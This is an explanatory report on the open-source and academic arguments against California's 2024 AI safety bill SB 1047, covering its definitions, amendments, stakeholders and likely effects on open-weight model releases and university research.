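# The open-source and academic case against California's SB 1047

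## What was SB 1047, and who opposed it in the name of open AI and research?

Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to test whether their models could cause a catastrophe and to guard against one. Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced it in February. Both houses passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. Large technology companies and business associations opposed the bill, as did many people who build or study AI models that anyone can download. The latter argued that developers who gave their models away could not meet the new duties, though companies that kept their models on their own servers could.

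### Weights, training and release

That objection depends on what a model consists of. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who runs the small laboratory Answer.AI, explained this to legislators in mid-June 2024 in *What policy makers need to know about AI* (Howard, 2024). He wrote that a language model is a short program plus a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. He printed the first ten weights of Meta's Llama 3 70B, then among the strongest downloadable models; they begin 0.0005, 0.0005, 0.0004, 0.0012. The program that uses them has fewer than 300 lines and mostly multiplies and adds. Text goes in as numbers, the program combines them with the weights, and the resulting numbers represent text.

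Training sets the values of the model's weights, which start out random. The computer runs a piece of text through the model, compares the output with the word that actually came next, and shifts the weights slightly so that the output would have been closer. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Engineers measure the total work in single arithmetic operations, or FLOP, and the threshold in SB 1047 was 10^26 FLOP. The bill's definition of a large "computing cluster" starts at 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of that size, running at full speed with no losses, would reach the threshold in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days.

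Fine-tuning is further training of the same kind, starting from the weights of a finished model. It takes little computation, since Howard put the first, general stage of training at more than 99% of the total. As an example of what fine-tuning can change, he cited Qwen 2 72B, a Chinese model whose answer to a question about Taiwan described it as an inseparable part of China. Outside developers fine-tuned the model for roughly 0.03% of the original training time, and the new version's answer described Taiwan as a sovereign state whose status is in dispute.

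Howard also distinguished release from deployment, two terms the bill's drafters had left undefined. Releasing a model means handing over its weights and code, while deploying it means running a system that uses them, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. Most of the big American companies deployed their best models without releasing them, but Meta released its own. A model whose weights anyone can download, run and modify is an open-weight model. People in the 2024 debate usually called such models "open source", though software engineers prefer a stricter use of that term. Once the weights are out, the developer cannot recall them or stop strangers from fine-tuning them, and nearly all of the open-source case against SB 1047 stems from that loss of control.

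### The bill and its passage

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in the version that reached Newsom, defined a "covered model" as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. A fine-tuned version counted as a new covered model if the fine-tuning alone took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost over $10 million.

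Before training a model, the developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, write a safety protocol that included a testing procedure, and publish a redacted copy of the protocol. Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", keep records detailed enough for outsiders to replicate the tests, and take reasonable care to install safeguards. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model. Critical harms included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from crimes by a model acting with little human oversight, as well as other harms of comparable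 severity. The bill would have required yearly outside audits starting in 2026.

The state's Attorney General would have enforced the bill through lawsuits. If a violation caused actual harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat violation. For a model just over the bill's $100 million threshold, the maximum penalties would have been about $10 million and $30 million. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models, with one seat for the open-source community and two for academic AI experts, would have approved the rules a state agency used to reset the computing thresholds from 2027. The bill also included a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant partly for researchers, which depended on funding in a later budget.

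Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) analysed the version of 20 March for a hearing on 2 April, and the full Senate passed the bill on 21 May by 32 votes to 1. On 15 August, with the bill in the Assembly, Wiener amended it heavily. The changes removed a planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and the penalty of perjury, and replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care". The Assembly passed the amended bill on 28 August by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate approved the amendments the next day by 30 to 9. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, objecting among other things that it classified models by size and ignored where people used them. The legislature did not override the veto by the 30 November deadline.

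### Those who asked for a different bill

In an early personal submission, dated 29 April, Howard (2024), in *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*, called the bill's intent commendable but its definition of a covered model far too broad. He asked the drafters to regulate risky uses, such as those in healthcare and criminal justice, instead of model development. His June article was more specific, proposing that the bill replace "model" with "system", add up the computation of all the models in a system, and attach duties only to deployment. A few days later, after hearing from the Assembly's privacy committee, Howard (2024), in *The definition of ‘Artificial Intelligence’ in SB 1047*, reported that the drafters had borrowed a definition originally meant for systems, which he took as support for the change. The amendment he requested was drastic, since it would have removed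 model release from the bill's scope. The final text still tied the developer's duties to covered models.

Three organisations wrote jointly to Wiener on 8 August: Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser; Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models; and EleutherAI, a research group that trains them. Mozilla (2024) published the letter. They praised CalCompute and thanked Wiener's staff for listening. They asked for a proper definition of "reasonable assurance", duties that a developer acting in good faith could realistically meet, and a statutory obligation to keep the computing thresholds current. They also asked for a broader legal definition of open source, because many developers release weights under licences with some restrictions.

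Mozilla spoke out again at the end of August, this time alone, after the legislature had passed the amended bill. Mozilla (2024) acknowledged "many of the positive changes" but still asked Newsom to "pursue alternatives". The statement does not use the word "veto", but it is hard to see how else Newsom could have granted the request. Mozilla's one specific complaint was that the new board would oversee the thresholds with no statutory duty to update them as AI proved safe. That is only partly right. The final text required yearly updates aimed at models that pose significant risk, and it set the $100 million floor in statute, where the board could not change it.

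### Those who wanted it stopped

Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who co-founded Google Brain and now runs the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, opposed the bill in any form. In his 5 June letter to readers, *Blenders Versus Bombs*, Ng (2024) compared a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb. He argued that making the motor's manufacturer liable for the bomb would make the blenders disappear too, and urged readers to speak out against the bill. In a second letter, *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, he called the bill an attack on open source. His letter after the veto, *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, opens with "We won!"

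Fei-Fei Li, co-director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, published a commentary on the bill in *Fortune* on 6 August. According to the California Chamber of Commerce, which also opposed the bill, Li called it "well-meaning" but warned of damage to open-source developers and academic AI, and wanted California to adopt a different policy (CalChamber, 2024). Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and a professor at New York University, more bluntly told policymakers not to listen to "fringe AI doomers", according to Context Fund's *Impacts Analysis of California's SB 1047*, a compilation by another opponent.

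LeCun also signed *Open Letter* (Stoica, Gonzalez, Zaharia and colleagues, 2024), which asked Newsom to veto the bill. Its first three signatories are Berkeley computer scientists. By 16 September the list had 228 entries, with at least four people listed twice. Nine signatories give a professor's title, and most of the rest are founders, executives, engineers and investors. The AI Alliance, an association launched by IBM and Meta whose members include Hugging Face and UC Berkeley, also opposed the bill. While Newsom was deciding, it published a statement repeating concerns it had raised in May.

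| Date (2024) | Document | Text it addressed | What its authors wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 April | Howard, submission | Spring draft in the Senate | Rules on uses, not on development |
| 5 June | Ng, first letter | Draft with a "hazardous capability" test | Defeat |
| Mid-June | Howard, article | June draft in the Assembly | Duties on deployed systems only |
| Summer | Ng, second letter | Bill still before the legislature | Defeat |
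| 6 August | Li, commentary reported by CalChamber | Draft before the August amendments | A different policy |
| 8 August | Mozilla, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, letter | Draft before the August amendments | Amendments |
| By 9 August | University of California researchers, statement reported by CalChamber | Draft before the August amendments | Defeat |
| End of August | Mozilla, statement | Final text | "Alternatives" |
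| 16 September | Stoica and colleagues, open letter | Final text | Veto |

Most of the detailed criticism concerns drafts that Wiener later changed. The two documents in the table that address the final text are both short. The veto letter doesn't discuss any specific clause, and the only arguments are in comments that individual signatories added underneath. Danielle Fong, who runs an energy company, addressed the amended wording in her comment, complaining that "reasonable care" was not clear enough.

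### A divided academy

The University of California statement was the work of individuals, not the university. CalChamber described the signatories as faculty, postdoctoral researchers and graduate students at seven UC campuses, joined by postdocs and graduate students from Stanford and the University of Southern California. Context Fund quoted what appears to be the same letter and counted 43 academics from California, 21 from elsewhere and 6 people from industry. The signatories wrote "as students and faculty" and worried mainly that developers would stop releasing the models used in their research. A similar letter from Caltech is also attributed in its title to individuals, "personnel and alumni", who called the bill a significant threat to their ability to advance research.

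Other academics, some of them at least as eminent, backed the bill. On 7 August, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) expressed "strong support" in *Letter to CA state leadership*. The colleagues were Stuart Russell, who teaches computer science at Berkeley, as Stoica does, and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig, who is hard to cast as an opponent of openness because he founded Creative Commons. They called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation" and pointed out that it required no licence or government permission to train or deploy a model and left companies to assess their own risks. Eight days later, Bengio (2024) made the case for the bill in *Fortune*, which had also published Li's case against it. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with LeCun, who opposed the bill, for the research behind modern AI.

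Another supporter, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, answered the common objection that such rules belong in federal law. His *In Support of SB 1047* says that supporters agreed but saw essentially no chance of Congress acting soon, and that nearly every AI company did business under California law anyway.

*SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a press release in which the bill's sponsors claimed the support of over 70 academic researchers. The UC letter had 64 academic signatories. Both lists include only people whom campaigners reached and persuaded, so they don't show what the typical AI researcher thought.

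### Interests on both sides

Each camp suspected the other of having money at stake, with some reason. Meta, whose Llama models were the leading American open-weight family, lobbied against the bill, as did Google and the startup incubator Y Combinator, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024). LeCun signed the veto letter under his university title while Meta employed him. The Carnegie Endowment's overview of the debate (2024) noted that Li was reportedly building an AI startup. Hugging Face's business depends on a supply of open models. The open-source campaign also overlapped a good deal with the investors' campaign. People from Meta, Nvidia, IBM and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz signed the veto letter, and when Ng thanked those who had defeated the bill, he listed the investors Martin Casado, Garry Tan, Marc Andreessen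 and Roelof Botha alongside LeCun, Li and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue.

Elon Musk supported the bill while running xAI, a competitor of OpenAI and Meta. xAI's head of legal, Rob Keele, signed a letter of support from staff at leading AI companies, which Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reported on 9 September. Anthropic, which sells access to its models but does not release their weights, concluded after the August amendments that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Howard had argued in June that rules on releasing models would not hurt such companies and might well help them. Jan Alberts, who signed the veto letter, alleged that supporters had set up companies to profit from the bill, but did not name any.

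OpenAI and Google, which both kept their best models closed, opposed SB 1047, which counts against the suspicion that closed laboratories wanted the law for their own benefit.

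## Would the developer of an open model have answered for what others did with it?

The opponents' central argument is that no developer can show in advance that every later version of an open model will be safe, because strangers can cheaply retrain released weights. A model that passes every safety test on the day of its release may behave quite differently a week later, after someone else has retrained it. If the law requires developers to prove the safety of all later versions before release, nobody can release the weights. In his June article, Howard drew this conclusion about any model above the bill's computing threshold.

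Howard's evidence was Qwen 2 72B, the Chinese model whose answer about Taiwan changed after outsiders fine-tuned it for about 0.03% of the original training time. Its answer about Xinjiang changed too. The original answer dismissed the detention camps for Uyghurs as a lie, while the fine-tuned version, Dolphin 2.9.2, gave an estimate of one million or more detainees. Qwen's maker, Alibaba, had good reason to make the original answers hard to change, because Chinese regulations require output that follows the official political line. Howard wrote that a few hours of fine-tuning on one modest computer can entirely change any model's behaviour. Under the draft he was criticising, the original developer would still have been responsible for a version like Dolphin.

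The example is good evidence that cheap fine-tuning can undo what a developer has taught a model to say, but weaker evidence that it can teach a model something it never learned. Qwen was presumably trained on reports about the camps, so Dolphin's makers only had to get it to discuss them. SB 1047 dealt with models helping people build weapons or attack infrastructure, where a lack of knowledge may be a bigger obstacle than a trained refusal.

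Ng objected in *Blenders Versus Bombs* to the term "hazardous capability". He wrote that it could make a developer liable if someone used its model to cause $500 million in damage, which was "practically impossible for any AI builder" to rule out. He added that nobody knew how to stop people from fine-tuning away an open model's safety training. The California Legislature's draft of 5 June, the date of his letter, partly supports his objection. Under that draft, a model had a hazardous capability even if the capability appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned it. But the draft required "reasonable assurance", which it defined as less than "full certainty or practical certainty". Gary Marcus, in *The misguided backlash against California’s SB-1047*, replied that developers only had to warrant that they expected no disaster or do their best to make one less likely. He asked why AI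 companies should get a free pass that no other industry has.

In their August letter, Mozilla, Hugging Face and EleutherAI compared an open model to a word processor, whose developer cannot promise that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. The comparison is weak because a ransom note can easily be written without a word processor, and the final bill counted only harms that the model caused or "materially enabled". The letter's point about testing was better. The draft required developers to name, before training, the tests and results that would be enough to give reasonable assurance, even about versions modified by other people. Wiener dropped that requirement a week later.

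### How the amendments changed the duty

| Version (2024) | Standard the developer had to meet | Copies the developer had to be able to shut down | Fine-tunes that stayed the original developer's responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 May | "Reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability | Copies in any person's possession | All |
| 5 June | "Reasonable assurance" | Copies the developer held | Up to 25% of the original computation |
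| Late June | "Reasonable assurance" | "A covered model", and derivatives the developer controlled | Below 3 × 10^25 operations |
| Final | "Reasonable care" | Only those the developer controlled | Those below 3 × 10^25 operations or $10 million, on the supporters' reading |

The complaint about a "kill switch" was justified at first. The May draft defined a full shutdown as stopping every copy on any computer in a person's "custody, control, or possession", which for downloadable weights could be anyone's computer. Accountable AI's *SB 1047*, a commentary in favour of the bill, conceded that the original wording was incompatible with open models. On 5 June, Wiener narrowed the definition to machines that the developer or the operator of a computing cluster controlled.

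The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then rewrote the definition so that a developer could build the off switch into the hardware instead of the model. Its analysis for the hearing on 18 June, *SB 1047* (2024), said the open-source community could "rest easy" because the models people downloaded would contain no "immutable kill switch".

Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) mostly rebuts the bill's critics, but it found an ambiguity in the amended definition of "full shutdown". The definition covered derivatives "controlled by a developer" and also "a covered model", without saying who had to control that model. A strict reader could have included copies that had left the developer's hands, so Li's warning in August that the shutdown requirement would kill open-source AI had some basis in the text. The final amendments limited the requirement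 to models the developer controlled. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Guide to SB 1047*, called the result a special exemption for open models, since their developers need not shut down copies they cannot reach. He thought this could become a serious problem if one of those copies proved dangerous.

Responsibility for fine-tuned versions was harder to settle. As the bill stood in May, according to Brookings, an outsider could alter a model indefinitely without becoming liable for it. Wiener's June draft moved responsibility to the outsider once the fine-tuning exceeded 25% of the original computation, and the privacy committee replaced the percentage with a fixed 3 × 10^25 operations. The two thresholds are equal for a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations. For larger models, the fixed threshold released the original developer after proportionally less fine-tuning, about 3% of the original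 computation for a model trained with 10^27 operations.

The committee's own analysts doubted that a developer could meet this duty. For a model just over the threshold, it meant guaranteeing that the model would stay safe after fine-tuning equal to nearly a third of its original training, and they wrote, "It is not clear that this is possible." They cited OpenAI's statement that fine-tuning starts to change a model's behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, which they put at roughly 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). For comparison, they gave a leaked figure of 13 trillion tokens for GPT-4's training data, about 65 million times as many.

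The committee's remedy was to let a state agency adjust the threshold starting in 2027. It is hard to see how that could have worked, because a threshold low enough to cover a 200,000-token fine-tune would have made hobbyists regulated developers.

In August Wiener added the $10 million minimum. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, presented it in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* as protection for the open-source ecosystem. Anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning would have no duties under the bill, and no agency could lower the figure. This protected people who modified open models but not the original developer, who on the supporters' reading was responsible for any version fine-tuned for less than that amount.

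The standard of care changed twice. In the spring, a developer seeking an exemption from most of the duties had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability. This became "reasonable assurance" in June and "reasonable care" in August. Reasonable care, the ordinary test in negligence law, means doing what a sensible person would have done in the circumstances. Brookings judged that the last change probably made the bill less rigorous but easier to predict, since courts have applied reasonable care for centuries.

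Ng found the word "reasonable" frightening in any form. In *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, he imagined a prosecutor persuading a jury, years after a release, that the developer's safeguards had been inadequate in hindsight. He also feared that developers could go to prison, because the bill required them to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. Wiener wrote to Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz, two other opponents, that "Good faith mistakes are not perjury." California law does require that the speaker know the statement is false. The August amendments still removed the perjury penalty.

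Ng was less careful when he quoted a duty to prevent unsafe modifications of a covered model and "all covered model derivatives". He followed that phrase with an ellipsis where the privacy committee's text has the words "controlled by the developer".

### The fine-tunes missing from the final text

The final bill's definitions leave an odd gap. The California Legislature defined four kinds of covered model derivative: an unmodified copy, a copy with modifications unrelated to fine-tuning, a copy combined with other software, and a fine-tuned copy. A fine-tuned copy counted only if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost that "exceeds ten million dollars". Read literally, a fine-tune costing $9 million is not a derivative. It isn't a new covered model either, because that also requires fine-tuning that costs more than $10 million. Nearly every fine-tune made so far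 would fall outside both definitions.

Lawyers summarised the clause in different ways:

- Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) repeated the literal wording.
- Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington, kept the $10 million minimum but turned the computing limit upside down, so that a derivative needed at least 3 × 10^25 operations.
- Pillsbury counted any fine-tuned covered model as a derivative, whatever it cost.

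Supporters of the bill interpreted the original developer's responsibility broadly. Mowshowitz wrote that the developer was still responsible for fine-tunes costing less than $10 million, and Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, agreed. The unsigned *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* defined a derivative as a copy or modified version.

The supporters' reading makes more sense of the scheme. Otherwise a developer would have answered for untouched copies and for some fine-tunes costing $20 million, but not for cheap fine-tunes. The July draft, as Foley & Lardner (2024) described it, had no dollar figure in this clause. The drafters probably copied the figure from the definition of a covered model without noticing its effect here. No court had to decide between the readings because the bill was vetoed.

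The gap would have helped open developers less than it seems to, because several duties did not depend on the word "derivative". The developer's safety protocol had to describe in detail how its tests assessed the risks of "post-training modifications", which included fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards. It also had to address the possibility that someone would use the model to create another dangerous one. Critical harms included those that the original covered model had "materially enabled", so a prosecutor could have argued that releasing the weights made a cheap fine-tune possible.

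The developer also could not have passed the risk on. Open licences usually disclaim all liability, but the bill would have voided any contract term that shifted liability under the bill to users in exchange for access. The developer would have had to submit annual compliance statements for as long as the model remained in public use, which might be indefinitely if its weights were circulating freely.

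### A worked example

Suppose a company trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations for $120 million, or 10^18 operations per dollar, and publishes the weights. A stranger fine-tunes it with 0.03% of the original computation, as Dolphin's makers did with Qwen. That takes 3.6 × 10^22 operations and costs about $36,000. To become responsible for the result, the stranger would have had to do more than 800 times as much fine-tuning, costing $30 million.

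The stranger then uses the new version to attack a power grid and causes $600 million in damage. The attack is a crime, but the stranger owed no duties under SB 1047. The company would have faced a civil penalty only if it had itself violated the bill, for example by never testing how modification might change the model, or by releasing it despite an unreasonable risk. The violation would also have had to cause death, injury, theft or damage to property, or pose an imminent threat to public safety, in 2026 or later. The maximum penalty would have been $12 million for a first violation and $36 million for a later one, and the $36,000 would not have affected either figure.

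The Attorney General could also have sought damages and punitive damages, which the bill did not cap. These were the larger exposure, at $600 million compared with $12 million. If no harm had yet occurred, the Attorney General could have asked for a court order, though Calvin noted that California courts grant those only against a threat of irreparable injury.

A company that had taken reasonable care would have had a strong defence. The bill listed four considerations for judging that care, including how the company's protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models. That comparison could have hurt an open developer, because its closed competitors can monitor users and cut them off, and a jury might have asked why the open developer could not do the same.

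### What supporters said

In his open letter, as Howard quoted it, Wiener promised that "almost all" open-source developers would face "literally no requirements". Those training models more powerful than any yet released would have to test for a handful of extreme capabilities and install reasonable safeguards if they found one. Howard answered that a developer can put safeguards into a system but not into a bare model. He also conceded that someone could always strip the safeguards out of an open-source system.

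Supporters disagreed about how far the duty reached. Accountable AI wrote that Meta would be responsible for its own safety practices but "not for versions run by others". Mowshowitz wrote that if a developer failed to take reasonable care and someone's fine-tune then caused a catastrophe, "the result remains on you". The final text fits Mowshowitz's account better. He added that the developer would be sued under existing negligence law anyway. Brookings likewise argued that the bill mattered to open release only where that law did not already impose a similar standard. But Brookings allowed that a jury might find it careless to release a dangerous model without restrictions, given that people had removed the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50.

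Safe Secure AI's *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, a page from the bill's supporters about an early version, said that developers could open-source a covered model if they tested it and reasonably determined that it lacked certain "highly hazardous capabilities". So a developer who found such a capability might have had to keep the weights private, which supporters saw as the purpose of the bill. Howard made the much broader argument that no covered model could pass.

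### Can a developer test for the worst case?

Before releasing its gpt-oss open-weight models in August 2025, OpenAI tried to estimate the worst that others could do with them. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe training the larger model, as an attacker might, to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then measuring what it could do. It scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models, it might have added slightly to the biology capabilities already available, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. The findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the models.

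This is close to the assessment SB 1047 would have required, and it refutes the argument in its general form. A developer can make a hostile version of its own model, find that it is not dangerous enough to matter, and release the original. But the study covers only two fields and the methods one well-equipped team used in 2025, and the weights will still be in circulation when methods improve.

The model was also far below the bill's thresholds. OpenAI said training it took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost less than $10 million at 2025 cloud prices. A model costing over $100 million would be more likely to fail such a test, and its developer would then need a safeguard that survives fine-tuning.

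The best evidence that a safeguard can survive further training comes partly from EleutherAI, which had signed the letter with Mozilla. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text about biological threats from the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. The models resisted up to 300 million tokens of further training on such text, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood, with no measured loss of unrelated abilities. That is about 1,500 times the 200,000 tokens that had worried the privacy committee's analysts, though they were concerned with changes in behaviour, not new knowledge. However, the models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example by a search tool.

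Later work is less encouraging. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei et al., 2025) examined models that process genetic and protein sequences instead of ordinary language, and whose developers had filtered hazardous data out of the training data. In some cases, fine-tuning quickly restored some of the missing ability, and the models showed traces of it even before fine-tuning. A developer who relied on filtering would therefore have to try to undo it before release, as OpenAI did with its own model's safety training. If the attempt succeeded and the recovered ability was dangerous enough, Howard would have been right that no known safeguard could make that model's weights safe to publish.

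## Would the bill have reduced open releases and academic research?

Few universities could afford to train a covered model, so few would have had to produce a safety protocol or undergo an audit. But their researchers study and adapt models whose weights large companies publish, and this research would suffer if those companies kept the weights private because of legal risk. In a comment under the *Open Letter* to Newsom, Siddhartha Jain, a research scientist at Nvidia, wrote that people working on open language models rely on ones that big organisations have already trained, and that the bill would make it "far too risky" for those organisations to publish the weights.

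The bill would have reduced open releases and academic research only if a company had trained an open model large enough to be covered, withheld it because of the bill, and left researchers with no good substitute.

### What the academics predicted

According to CalChamber, the University of California signatories made three main arguments. They expected that the bill would lead companies to release fewer open models, which would hurt research. They called forecasting AI risk and assessing AI "capability" unscientific. They also thought the bill's "near term carve outs" for open-weight models were insufficient.

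The complaint that safety testing is immature strengthens the complaint that the bill would discourage open releases. If no test can reliably distinguish a dangerous model from a safe one, a company's lawyers cannot say whether publishing the weights would be reasonable, and the cautious choice is to withhold them. Representative Zoe Lofgren raised a similar doubt when she wrote to Wiener that the bill relied on federal guidance that did not exist yet, though the final text only required developers to "consider" such guidance. On 19 August, after the last big amendments, the House Science Committee Democrats published another letter, which described AI safety standards and evaluations as badly underdeveloped. Wiener replied in *Setting the Record Straight* that waiting for perfect information before reducing a risk "simply does not hold water". His argument is a good reason to legislate early,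 but it would not have reassured a company deciding whether to publish its weights.

The carve-outs were presumably the bill's thresholds, which no open model of the time clearly exceeded. The think tank R Street published a coalition letter about an earlier draft. The signatories accepted that the bill would ban no existing open model, but predicted "a gradual legislated phasing out" of open models near the frontier. They argued that as the leading companies spent more on training, the companies' newest models would pass a fixed threshold, leaving researchers with older or weaker ones.

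In *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm*, Li (2024) worried about teaching as well as research. Computer science students learn by studying open-weight models, and she asked how universities could train the next generation without "the proper models and data". Students and academic researchers already had far less data and computing power than the big companies. She expected the shutdown requirement to make this worse, because people would hesitate to build on programs that someone else might delete. The August amendments to the shutdown requirement removed most of that worry.

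Li conceded that academic models fell below the bill's threshold, but argued that they might not stay there if governments invested more in public-sector and academic AI, as she had urged President Biden to do. She described the threshold as a certain amount of computing power "or" a cost of $100 million, whereas the final text required both. The bill would probably have exempted government laboratories, however much they spent, because the California Legislature defined a developer as a "person" and ended its list of persons with "any other nongovernmental organization". The University of California would arguably have been exempt too, but Stanford, a private university, would not.

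Several professors added comments to the veto letter. Joseph Gonzalez of Berkeley wrote that the bill would "kill" open model development, which he considered essential to AI research. Surya Ganguli of Stanford compared open models to the open software behind the internet and operating systems, and asked Newsom to regulate how models are used and not to make people "scared" to release them. William Wang, who holds a chair in AI at UC Santa Barbara, predicted that the bill would divert resources from core academic programmes at UC campuses. He did not explain how, and it is hard to see. A campus that trained no covered model had no duties as a developer, and the bill's rules for computing clusters applied only to clusters the size of tens of thousands of Nvidia H100 chips.

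### Who would have had duties

Supporters answered that the bill did not apply to academics or small companies. Bengio and colleagues wrote that training costs above $100 million were "out of reach for all but the largest startups". Brookings called the claim that the bill did apply to these groups potentially the most widespread misrepresentation of it. One example was Andreessen Horowitz's assertion that the bill covered fine-tuning regardless of cost, which Brookings traced to a misreading of the definition of "developer". Li had also written that "budding coders and entrepreneurs" could not predict every use of their models. Marcus, in *Dear Fei-Fei*, replied that they would not have to, because the bill required only reasonable safeguards against specific, very serious harms.

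The supporters were right about direct burdens. Only a well-funded startup could have crossed the bill's threshold. Li's own company, World Labs, had raised $230 million by the time of the veto, according to Fortune (2024), and would have had to spend over 40% of that to train a covered model from scratch.

The $100 million floor does not resolve Jain's objection, however, because the companies above it train the models whose weights others use. A doctoral student who fine-tunes a model for $500 would have no duties under the bill, but could not do that work if the company that trained the model decided not to release it. The AI Alliance made this argument about startups, predicting that they would lose access to advanced models and depend more on proprietary ones.

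How much academics would have lost depends on what they study. Some research, such as tracing where a model learned something, needs the training data as well as the weights, and the big companies' releases are of limited use for that. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full data recipe required by the formal definition of open-source AI. Smaller groups do publish their data. Lambert's Harvard guest lecture *Open Language Models* (2026) listed EleutherAI, the research institute Ai2, Hugging Face and the Marin project among them, and a public consortium in Switzerland has released a national model with its data and code. But these models would not have replaced a missing frontier model for researchers studying the strongest systems.

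### Would universities have crossed the threshold?

In their August letter, Mozilla, Hugging Face and EleutherAI predicted that startups, researchers and academic institutions would soon exceed the bill's computing threshold because computing was advancing so fast. They may well have been right about the number of operations, but the bill covered only models that also met a cost test, as Bengio and colleagues had pointed out the day before. Wiener had written in May, in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (2024), that he was exploring ways to protect startups and academics. The original definition had counted only computing power, and according to Brookings, the drafters added the cost test because powerful computing gets cheaper.

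Suppose a dollar buys 10^18 operations, so 10^26 operations cost $100 million. If the price halves, the same training costs $50 million and falls outside the bill, and only models trained with more than 2 × 10^26 operations could be covered. The state agency could not have extended the bill to the $50 million model because it had no power to lower the dollar threshold, which would also have risen with inflation. Because developers were to use prices at the start of training, a later fall in prices would have exempted new models but not those already covered. A private university would therefore have become a regulated developer only by spending over $100 million on training one model, or over $10 million on fine-tuning a model that was already covered.

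R Street's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024) objected that nobody could determine the "average market price" of cloud computing, since large customers negotiate discounts. The bill required only a reasonable assessment by the developer, and the difficulty would have mattered only to developers close to the bill's cost threshold, not to a laboratory spending $2 million.

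Large companies would have had less protection, since they tend to spend more on each generation of models even as operations get cheaper. Still, it is uncertain whether any open-weight model has passed both tests. Meta put the training of Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model it had released when Newsom vetoed the bill, at 3.8 × 10^25 operations, less than 40% of the threshold. OpenAI's gpt-oss was also far below the threshold. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes a table of models with a column for training operations but none for cost, so even a complete set of its estimates would not show whether a model passed the cost test.

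*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranked Amazon Ergo as the leading American open-weight model in December 2026. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters but uses only about 55 billion for each token. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, or about 3.3 × 10^11 operations per token for Ergo. At that rate, Amazon would have needed about 300 trillion tokens to reach the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations, more than twenty times the leaked figure for GPT-4. That seems unlikely for the main stage of training. But this rough estimate leaves out the large amount of reinforcement learning that developers now add, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores.

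If Ergo is below the threshold, SB 1047 would not have covered the best American open model. The bill might have given companies a reason to keep open models just under the threshold, which would have left researchers with somewhat less capable models without stopping releases altogether.

### CalCompute

The bill's one direct benefit to academics was CalCompute, a planned publicly owned cloud platform with staff to run it and help people use it. The University of California was to host it if possible. The plan addressed part of Li's complaint about the shortage of computing power in universities.

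The legislature passed only the preparation for such a cluster. A consortium of fourteen members, drawn from universities, national laboratories, labour organisations, public-interest groups and state agencies, was to write a framework by 1 January 2026. It would have covered the cost to the state, possible sources of funding, and how to choose users and projects. The work would have begun only if a later budget paid for it. The R Street coalition told Newsom that the amendments had reduced CalCompute to "a mere feasibility study" that might never lead to anything, a harsh but fair description of the text.

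If completed, CalCompute, the bill's proposed public computing cluster, would have let researchers run and fine-tune models too large for their own machines. It would not have made up for companies keeping their weights private unless the state had also paid to train a very large public model. Legislators revived the plan after the veto, and the California Assembly's analysis of SB 53, the 2025 successor bill, describes a similar consortium.

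### Open-weight models in late 2026

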